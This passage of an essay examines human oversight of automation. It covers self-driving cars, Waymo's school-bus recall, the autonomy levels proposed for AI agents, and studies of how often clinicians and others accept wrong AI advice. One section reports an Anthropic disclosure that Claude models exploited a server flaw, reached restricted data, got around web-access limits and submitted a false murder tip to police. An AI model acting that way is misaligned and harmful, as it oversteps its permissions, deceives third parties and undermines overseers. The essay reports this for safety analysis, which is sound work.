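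The software caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some participants and a varying share for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant software were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it had missed. Consistent behavior, which engineers work hard to build into automation, seems to make people less watchful.

The experiments also complicate Bainbridge's point about attention. When participants had nothing to do except monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. So watching may not be the whole problem, at least within half an hour. People stop checking when they have something else to do, and most people who supervise automation do have something else to do, even if it is only a phone. (The 20-minute figure doesn't explain Tempe, although the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The NTSB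 found that the operator was distracted throughout the trip.)

In 2014 Onnasch and co-authors combined the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. As automation took over later stages of a task, or more of each stage, routine performance improved, but people became less aware of the situation and performance when the automation failed got worse. They summarised the studies by statistical significance, so the result is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size.

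The losses seemed most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. Systems that only advise can make this choice too. Software that recommends a dose, for example, has already chosen what to do, even though a nurse still programs the pump.

Jamieson and Skraaning extend their doubts about such schemes to these 18 studies. They think complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers would do better to study the real setting and draw principles from that. This is a fair reason not to apply any number from a simulator to a control room. But the evidence for the basic worry doesn't come only from laboratories. The Tempe operator was doing the real job, with training and written instructions to watch the road and keep her hands near the wheel.

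### One fault in thousands of vehicles

A tired driver who misjudges a pedestrian makes one mistake in one car, whereas every car with Uber's software would have discarded the same pedestrian's tracking history in the same way. The number of errors a software fault causes is roughly the number of copies in use, multiplied by how often each copy meets the triggering situation and by how long the fault goes uncorrected. If 3,000 cars each meet the situation once a month and a fix takes two months, the fault causes 6,000 errors.

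This doesn't by itself make software worse than people. Three thousand human drivers with the same average error rate would make as many mistakes. But their mistakes would be scattered and have different causes, while a software fault can make every car fail in the same place for the same reason. On the other hand, one good update can fix every car, which no one has been able to do with human drivers.

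Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, offers a recent example. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, US regulators opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia didn't properly stop for one. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company identified a software problem that contributed to such incidents, in which a car might slow or stop for the bus at first and then drive on.

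The fix took longer than Waymo expected. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses. School Bus Fleet reported that five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. Tanya Topka, who directed the federal office that investigates vehicle defects, asked Waymo whether it had stopped running cars during school hours, as the district wanted, and whether it would issue a recall.

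Waymo updated the software again on 17 November and declined to suspend service. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles, which meant changing their software. Most of them had presumably never passed a school bus illegally, but all ran the same generation of Waymo's driving system.

The violations continued after the recall. Education Week (2026) reported that by late January 2026 the district had counted 23 and the NTSB had opened its own investigation. Philip Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully addressed the problem. Either the update was incomplete or the cars were passing buses for more than one reason.

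None of these incidents involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), which also quotes Waymo's claim that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. That could be true. Austin recorded thousands of illegal passes in the same school year, and School Bus Fleet reported that, according to officials, people were driving in the vast majority of them. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so we can't tell from these counts which is safer without also knowing how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus.

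Counts do show that a known fault can last for months, even when it is watched more closely than most software faults are. The district had cameras on its buses, reported each case to the police and told the company, and the violations still continued.

### Does the risk rise with the control people give up?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that it does, and that people face greater risks as users hand more control to an AI agent. By an agent they mean software that can make plans to suit its context in an unpredictable environment. They describe five levels:

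1. The model produces output, but has no influence on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a developer has written.
3. The model chooses which of the developer's functions to run, and with what inputs.
4. The model also decides what to do next and when to stop, over many steps.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

They argue in part that errors build up. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task takes 50 steps. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the agent completes the task without a mistake only about 61% of the time. Steps that are each harmless can also combine to cause harm, which is hard to prevent by checking each step separately.

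At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can run, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth level, the agent can write code that its developers never foresaw and that their limits may not cover. This is the only level at which Mitchell and colleagues oppose building agents. They accept that more autonomy can bring more help and efficiency, but they think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance.

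They reached these conclusions by collecting descriptions of agents from research, product marketing, surveys and news, then considering how autonomy would affect each of 14 values, such as safety and privacy. They didn't compare accident rates. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, also from 2025, takes up their claim but mentions dissenters, among them Riesen, who made a moral case in 2022 for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. The paper objects that Riesen didn't explain how anyone would verify that the weapons reliably obey those laws.

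The argument from ceded control is convincing for a single job, because an agent that can do more things has more ways to do the wrong one. The argument works less well for comparing different jobs, because the five levels measure how much freedom the software has and leave out how bad or how fast the harm would be. The insulin controller has hardly any freedom, since it only fills in one number for a function that somebody else wrote, but an error can kill the patient. An agent that writes and runs its own code on a sealed computer is at the top of the scale, but its worst error might only waste some electricity.

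Keeping people in control also has drawbacks. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. And where harm takes a second or two, waiting for a person's approval can let it happen, so an emergency brake that needed approval would be useless.

A person can also turn a correct action into a wrong one, as in one of the Austin cases. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car that met a school bus on the morning of 12 January. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active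 signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed that bus. In this case, the software had acted correctly until a remote assistant wrongly corrected it. The incident shows that adding a person adds another possible source of error. But one incident doesn't show that remote assistants make the cars less safe overall, since they may prevent many mistakes that investigators never see.

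Mitchell and colleagues give a contrasting example from 1980, when American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the alarm was false only when they compared different warning systems. A person's judgement is valuable when there are some minutes to spare and a second source of information to check, as there were then. The Tempe operator had no spare time or second source once the car was a second away.

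### Claude on real websites

Software agents don't usually threaten anyone's life in seconds, but they can act for a long time without anyone looking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes actions its Claude models shouldn't have taken on real websites and servers, during both tests and the company's own everyday use. Claude had exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data, and got around limits on its web access.

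Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

In the case that drew the most attention, Anthropic had asked a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page with a public tip form for an unsolved murder. The model filled in and submitted the form, claiming to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic, that the page contained no description of the killer.

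Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police in the week of 5 October. The police then found that their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

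Anthropic found out 72 days after Claude submitted the form. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could by then have spent time on a false lead or raised a family's hopes, and deleting the record wouldn't have undone that. A spam filter stopped the tip, but nobody had installed it to guard against Claude's errors, so the low impact is weak evidence that the arrangement was safe.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task. The police tip seems to be a different kind of failure. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. A better-behaved model might have recognised that it shouldn't use a murder inquiry for an example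 task. A person who had to approve each submission would very likely have recognised this too, and because the task had no deadline, the delay would have done almost no harm.

Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch cases like these. In those tests, Claude could still fill in a form wrongly, but the form would no longer reach anyone outside the company.

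## AI that advises: how often wrong advice becomes a wrong decision

When the insulin model sets the pump, every wrong dose it computes reaches the patient unless another safeguard blocks it. If the model only recommends doses, a wrong one does no harm until the nurse programs it into the pump, so her protection depends on how often she adopts wrong recommendations. If she adopts one in ten, she stops the other nine, but if she adopts nine in ten, the patient is almost as exposed as if the model set the pump.

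The quantity that matters is the chance that a person adopts the advice, given that the advice is wrong. It can be called the *acceptance rate* for wrong advice, and it gives a simple formula:

wrong decisions caused by advice = recommendations × share that are wrong × acceptance rate

Suppose the model makes 10,000 recommendations and 1% are wrong. If nurses adopt 30% of the wrong ones, 30 patients get a wrong dose because of the model, compared with 100 if the model acted by itself.

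### Why agreement and accuracy don't give the answer

A hospital can easily count how often its staff agree with an advisory tool, but a high count may only mean that most of the advice was good, as in the insulin trial by Ying and colleagues.

The average accuracy of people using the tool can also be misleading. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommended doses are wrong. A nurse who accepts every recommendation gets 950 right. A second nurse corrects 25 of the wrong doses but also replaces 25 good doses with bad ones, so she gets 950 right as well, even though she accepts only half of the wrong advice. Which nurse is safer depends on whose mistakes are bigger. If the model sometimes suggests 14 units instead of 4, and the doses the second nurse chooses herself are never off by more than one unit, most patients would prefer the second nurse.

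### How researchers measure acceptance

Researchers need many examples of wrong advice to measure how often people accept it, but a good aid produces few. They therefore plant errors or pick cases that they know the software gets wrong.

Measuring how often wrong advice causes a wrong decision also requires knowing what people would have decided without the advice. Cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too, so a doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the software may have reached it alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced diagnoses, but the doctors saw them in only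 140, chosen at random.

When the assistant was wrong and the doctors could see its suggestions, their first diagnosis matched a wrong one in 29 of 51 cases, or 57%. When it was wrong and they couldn't see its suggestions, their first diagnosis still matched in 19 of 47 cases, or 40%. So most of the apparent acceptance would probably have happened anyway. After statistical adjustment the difference was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +37, so the experiment was too small to establish that the advice misled anyone. The doctors did do better overall with the assistant. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three about 75% of the time, compared with 62% without it. (The assistant's maker, Medsys AI, is among the authors' affiliations.)

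Another approach is to record the person's own answer first, then show the advice and let them change their mind. If they switch from a right answer to a wrong one, the advice is the likely reason. Medical researchers call such a switch a *negative consultation*. However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), a review of research on AI that explains its advice, reports that people rely on AI more if they see its recommendation before forming a view. Most real software shows its advice straight away, so experiments that ask for the person's answer first may underestimate how often people accept advice in ordinary use.

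When the advice is a number, people can also adopt part of it. Researchers measure this with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. If a nurse first thinks of 4 units, sees the model's recommendation of 14 and settles on 9, she has more than doubled the dose despite rejecting the recommendation. The weight is (9 − 4) ÷ (14 − 4), or 0.5.

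### Mammograms with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and put each into a BI-RADS category, the standard classification that helps doctors decide whether a woman needs more tests. Next to each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it themselves.

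The system's first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes are from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the journal's publisher.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
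|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI suggested the wrong category. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to needless tests for a healthy woman.

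These figures give only an upper limit on how often the radiologists accepted a wrong suggestion, because they could have rejected it and chosen a different wrong category. For the inexperienced group, that limit is about 80%. The radiologists read no mammograms without a suggestion, so we don't know how many they would have got wrong alone. They disagreed with about one in five of the correct suggestions, so they weren't simply copying them.

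In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) considers this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but cautions against applying the figures to real clinics. The AI was simulated, the readings had no consequences for patients, and the error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. But the high error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate the problem. Radiologists who notice that an aid is often wrong have a reason to stop trusting it, so they might accept a larger share of the errors from an aid that is wrong once in 200 cases.

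Average accuracy can also hide how often people accept wrong advice. The aid was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and the inexperienced group's overall accuracy works out at about 62%. If the aid had been wrong in only 2% of cases and the group had responded in the same way, their accuracy would have been about 78.5%, barely lower than with a perfect aid. A hospital that tracked only the average would not notice that its staff were accepting wrong advice.

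### Real software and its own mistakes

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of a made-up AI by using a commercial product. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries that can burst. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. In ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there.

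Each radiologist rated how likely an aneurysm was at each location, from "certainly not present" to "certainly present". At the places the software had wrongly marked, the three inexperienced radiologists chose "certainly not present" 19 times out of 30 without the software and 7 times with it. For the three moderately experienced radiologists, the count fell from 18 to 14, which could be due to chance. For the three very experienced radiologists, the count was 19 both with and without the software.

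The false marks also led inexperienced readers to recommend more follow-up MRI scans for aneurysms that didn't exist, 21 compared with 9 when they worked alone.

But the same inexperienced readers found every real aneurysm with the software's help and only 69% of them without it, which clearly benefited patients who had one. Whether the software appears helpful or harmful therefore depends on whether one looks only at missed aneurysms or only at false marks. All the groups also read faster with it.

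Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up on anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences. So people may act on advice they don't believe. Making these radiologists more sceptical of the software wouldn't change this, because they would follow up despite their doubts.

Pathologists face a similar task when they estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. If fewer than 25% are, direct DNA sequencing may miss a mutation that matters for treatment. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts make this estimate for 20 images, then repeat it two weeks later with a working AI model's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

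In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), the experts moved from the correct side of the 25% line to the wrong side, in line with the AI's wrong estimate. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. The rate must be higher as a share of wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. But some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI, since a pathologist who looks at the same image twice may give two different numbers. The experts never repeated the task without the AI, so we can't tell how many.

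Correct advice moved an expert's estimate to the right side of the threshold that decides which test a patient gets only 29 times. Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it. An aid can apparently make estimates more accurate overall and still move a few to the wrong side of the threshold.

The experts gave the AI's estimates almost as much weight as their own first estimates, averaging 0.51 on a scale similar to the weight of advice. Averaging two independent estimates is sensible if the judges are equally good. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was wrong, though by less.

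### Cadets and the public

A military experiment measures acceptance more directly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of a similar age and had been to university. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

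They counted only the easier trials with AI advice, where people could check the answer against a guide.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all counted trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The bottom row is a better guide to how often people accept wrong advice, because the top row includes trials in which the AI was right. The adjustment accounts for differences in age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

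Even the figures in the bottom row are probably too low, because they seem to include people whose first answer was wrong and who therefore already agreed with the bad advice. In the practice rounds, the public got only 52% right, little better than chance, while the cadets got 77%. If their first answers in the experiment were about as accurate, then among people who started with the right answer, roughly 35% of the public and 11% of the cadets gave it up.

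Kahn and colleagues also report that people rejected correct advice in 45.1% of trials for the public and 44.4% for the cadets, much more often than they followed wrong advice. These figures are hard to interpret, because the number of trials they counted for the public, 1,592, is about what you would get by including every easy trial with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the person's first answer. If so, many of the "rejections" were by people who had the right answer from the start and kept it. A reliably measured rate this high would be an important reason not to worry too much about automation bias, since ignoring a good aid can be just as deadly as following a bad one.

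The researchers think West Point's training, which includes the use of AI, may explain why the cadets did better, though they say they can't prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had much more experience of AI, and the cadets were answering questions about work they expected to do for a living.

### Wrong advice from language models

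A language model can present a wrong diagnosis in fluent, confident prose, which might make it more persuasive than a mark on a scan. Sánchez describes a randomised trial that gave some doctors deliberately wrong advice from a language model. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and consulting the model was optional. For one group, the model's suggestions contained serious clinical errors in three of the six written cases. The other group received the suggestions unaltered.

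Physicians who received the erroneous suggestions reasoned less accurately, so the course didn't fully protect them. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. Replacing an AI adviser with a human consultant who made the same mistakes might therefore do little to reduce wrong decisions.

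The way a model presents its advice may matter more. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some of the radiologists worked alone, and others had advice from GPT-4, by now an old model, complete with whatever mistakes it made. The advice came in one of three formats, and the researchers counted how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's when GPT-4 was wrong:

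- With a single diagnosis and little or no explanation, they matched 25% to 31% of the time.
- With a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they matched the top one 63% to 80% of the time.
- With step-by-step reasoning towards a diagnosis, they matched 30% of the time.

(The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong.)

The list's poor result is surprising, since doctors make such lists to avoid fixing on one idea too early. Perhaps a list looks thorough, so people feel that someone has already considered the alternatives. But the formats are hard to compare because the radiologists in different groups weren't facing the same errors. GPT-4's top answer was wrong in seven cases with the list, five with the single diagnosis and four with the step-by-step reasoning, which did best. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong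 in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer statistically significant.

### Experts doing their own work

There is a good argument that experiments exaggerate the problem. Ziadeh and Knoche compared the participants in ten studies that found automation bias with those in four that didn't. Five of the ten used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for quick tasks, to judge things like whether a criminal would reoffend. People who are paid by the task and have no stake in the answer have little reason to check the advice before accepting it. Two more studies used people with relevant expertise but gave them unfamiliar tasks. The remaining three had experts doing work like their own, and found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias also had experts doing familiar work.

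This pattern is a good reason not to apply a figure from crowd workers to a hospital ward, but it doesn't show that experts are safe from wrong advice. Seven studies is a small number, and the radiologists in the mammography experiment were experts doing a familiar task, even if no patient's treatment depended on it. Experts at work also face pressures that experiments leave out, such as a long queue of patients or the fear of a lawsuit.

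The best evidence for the optimistic view is a cardiology trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026). Two general cardiologists assessed the records of each of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease, one with help from AMIE, an experimental medical model from Google, and one without. Specialists in inherited heart disease then judged the assessments without knowing which had been made with AMIE. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. The assisted cardiologists also left out important content about half as often.

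AMIE's output sometimes included fabricated information, such as an abnormality that appeared in none of the patient's reports. The cardiologists reported a fabrication that was likely to be clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. AMIE often corrected its answer when they challenged it. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists identify most such fabrications.

The trial's data don't establish this. The 6.5% is the share of cases in which a cardiologist noticed a serious fabrication, and a cardiologist who was fooled by one wouldn't have reported it. To work out an acceptance rate, somebody would have to check all of AMIE's output independently and count the false statements that ended up in the final assessments. The trial does show that doctors with an imperfect adviser can make fewer serious errors than doctors without one. That result matters more than the acceptance rate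 to a hospital choosing between an AI adviser and no AI. If the hospital is instead deciding whether to let the AI advise or act, it needs the acceptance rate, which determines how much the doctor's review is worth.

### What moves the acceptance rate

Skill at the task has the most consistent effect on whether people follow wrong advice. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best in both the mammography and the aneurysm experiments, and pathologists with more years of practice relied less on the AI. This is probably because experts can compare the advice with their own answer. A new nurse who doesn't know a normal insulin dose can't tell that 14 is unusual.

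Knowing about AI has a less simple effect than knowing the job. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn, whose public survey the West Point study later drew on, found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little accepted its advice too readily, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI could in principle make staff more trusting without making them better at spotting errors.

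*Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment, highlighted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which 2,784 people extracted figures on greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports. For each of ten tables, they saw a suggested answer that they believed came from an AI, though the researchers had written the wrong answers by hand to imitate common mistakes by language models. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had expressed a favourable view of AI in a survey a week earlier.

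The participants could have found the right figure by reading the table in front of them, but even that little extra work put some of them off. Many professional decisions are much harder to check. Sánchez suggests that this may be why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, while a doctor checking a written diagnosis has to redo most of the reasoning. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would also apply to the insulin dose. To check the number 14, the nurse has to go back to the patient's glucose, meals and recent doses and work out the dose herself.

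The evidence on time pressure is more mixed. In the pathology experiment, the number of right-to-wrong changes was 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown. But the experts relied more on the AI when they were rushed, and the estimates they changed for the worse were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. With so few cases, that gap could be partly due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues also cite one earlier study in which time pressure made people rely on automation more and another in which it made them rely on it less. A ten-second timer may also be a poor imitation of a hospital, where the pressure comes from the number of patients still waiting.

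Finally, people respond to an aid's record, or to what they hear about it. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested, while the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is accurate. But a good record also makes people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This matches what Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in their flight simulator.

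A better model can lead nurses to accept a larger share of its wrong advice without making patients worse off. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and nurses adopt 30% of its wrong doses, 30 wrong doses get through in 1,000 recommendations. If a better model is wrong 1% of the time and nurses trust it enough to adopt 90% of its wrong doses, only 9 get through. Patients are safer because the model makes fewer mistakes, even though the nurses now stop only one in ten of them.

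## Is advice safer because a person can refuse it?

The main reason people give for ranking advice as safer than action is that a nurse who sees a recommendation of 14 units can refuse it and program 4. The argument rests on five premises:

1. She has the information she needs to judge the advice.
2. She has the time to judge it.
3. She has the skill to tell wrong advice from right.
4. She has the standing to say no, so that refusing won't get her into trouble.
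5. Her errors are independent of the model's, so that a case that fools the model is no more likely than any other to fool her.

If all five hold, the argument works. Suppose the model gets 5% of doses wrong, and the nurse fails to spot a wrong dose 5% of the time. A wrong dose then reaches the patient only when both fail, about once in 400 doses. If the model set the pump itself, a wrong dose would reach the patient once in 20.

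### Information and time

A nurse often has information the model lacks. If she has just seen a patient vomit his lunch, she knows that the dose the model calculated for that meal is too high. The psychologist Paul Meehl's name for cases in which a person correctly identifies an algorithm's error is "broken leg" cases. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) use this term and describe such cases as relatively uncommon.

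More often the nurse and the model have the same figures, but she doesn't know how the model got from them to 14. The obvious remedy is to have the software explain its answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested this with 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public, who judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. In most rounds they also saw a verdict from GPT-4, which was wrong in 4 of every 20 cases. The table shows how often people gave the wrong answer in the cases GPT-4 got wrong.

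| What people saw | Tutors | Public |
|---|---|---|
| No AI verdict | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| The AI's verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| The verdict with written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |

The written reasons made people more likely to accept a wrong verdict. Chen and colleagues also tried highlighting the relevant words in the tutor's reply, but this had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong verdicts. Neither kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate overall, and both took time to read. People spent about 11 seconds on each case with written reasons and about 6 with the verdict alone.

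Other attempts have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. The measures tested helped in seven experiments, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so we know very little about whether such measures work for professionals.

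The FDA withholds its exemption from software for time-critical decisions, but people can also lack the time to check advice in routine work. If a nurse needs four minutes to work out a dose herself and has 30 doses to give, checking them all takes two hours. A hospital that bought the software to save those two hours is unlikely to let her spend them checking. There is little direct evidence on time pressure, though, and the pathologists with a ten-second countdown switched to wrong estimates no more often than those without one.

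### Skill, and whether people lose it

A good checker has to accept correct advice as well as reject wrong advice. The tutors in the experiment by Chen and colleagues were more sceptical of the AI than the public were, but no better at telling when it was wrong. They followed fewer of its wrong verdicts, but they also overrode more of its correct ones and were less accurate overall.

More worryingly, people may lose the skill by working with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

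Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could examine how doctors did without it. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found one in 145 of 648 examinations done without the software (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and the rate fell at all four centres.

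This was an observational study, so something else may have caused the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the centres see more patients from the waiting list. If so, the doctors' total workload may have grown by less than this count did, but the mix of patients may also have changed.

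Zhou (2025), reviewing the study for American gastroenterologists in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They found no sign that doctors missed advanced adenomas or cancers more often.

Osmani also doubted that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might just have changed their habits. A later Norwegian trial gives some support to this. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations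 in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards than before. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the software is gone. Their trial could have missed a small loss, because they counted polyps by size, without laboratory confirmation, and some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

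In another study, by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection without the software held up over three years. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve with three years' practice anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the Polish study, propose that doctors reallocate skill instead of losing it. If software reliably spots polyps, doctors may spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. They see no harm in this as long as hospitals ensure doctors can still manage without the software, for example by having them practise with it switched off. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their own study as hypothesis-generating.

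The evidence for lasting loss of skill is therefore weak. In a review published in October 2026, Sánchez found that only the Polish study offered direct evidence of it in medicine. But the premise can fail without any lasting loss. A doctor who could find a polyp, but no longer looks as hard because software usually finds it, won't catch the one the software misses.

### Standing to say no

A person can doubt the advice and still follow it, as two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would. Allan Tucker, another expert the Science Media Centre consulted, said that a doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing with the AI may seem less risky.

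Accepting a system's advice may not protect a person from blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examined how people assigned blame after accidents in highly automated systems, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447. She argued that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. The title refers to the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

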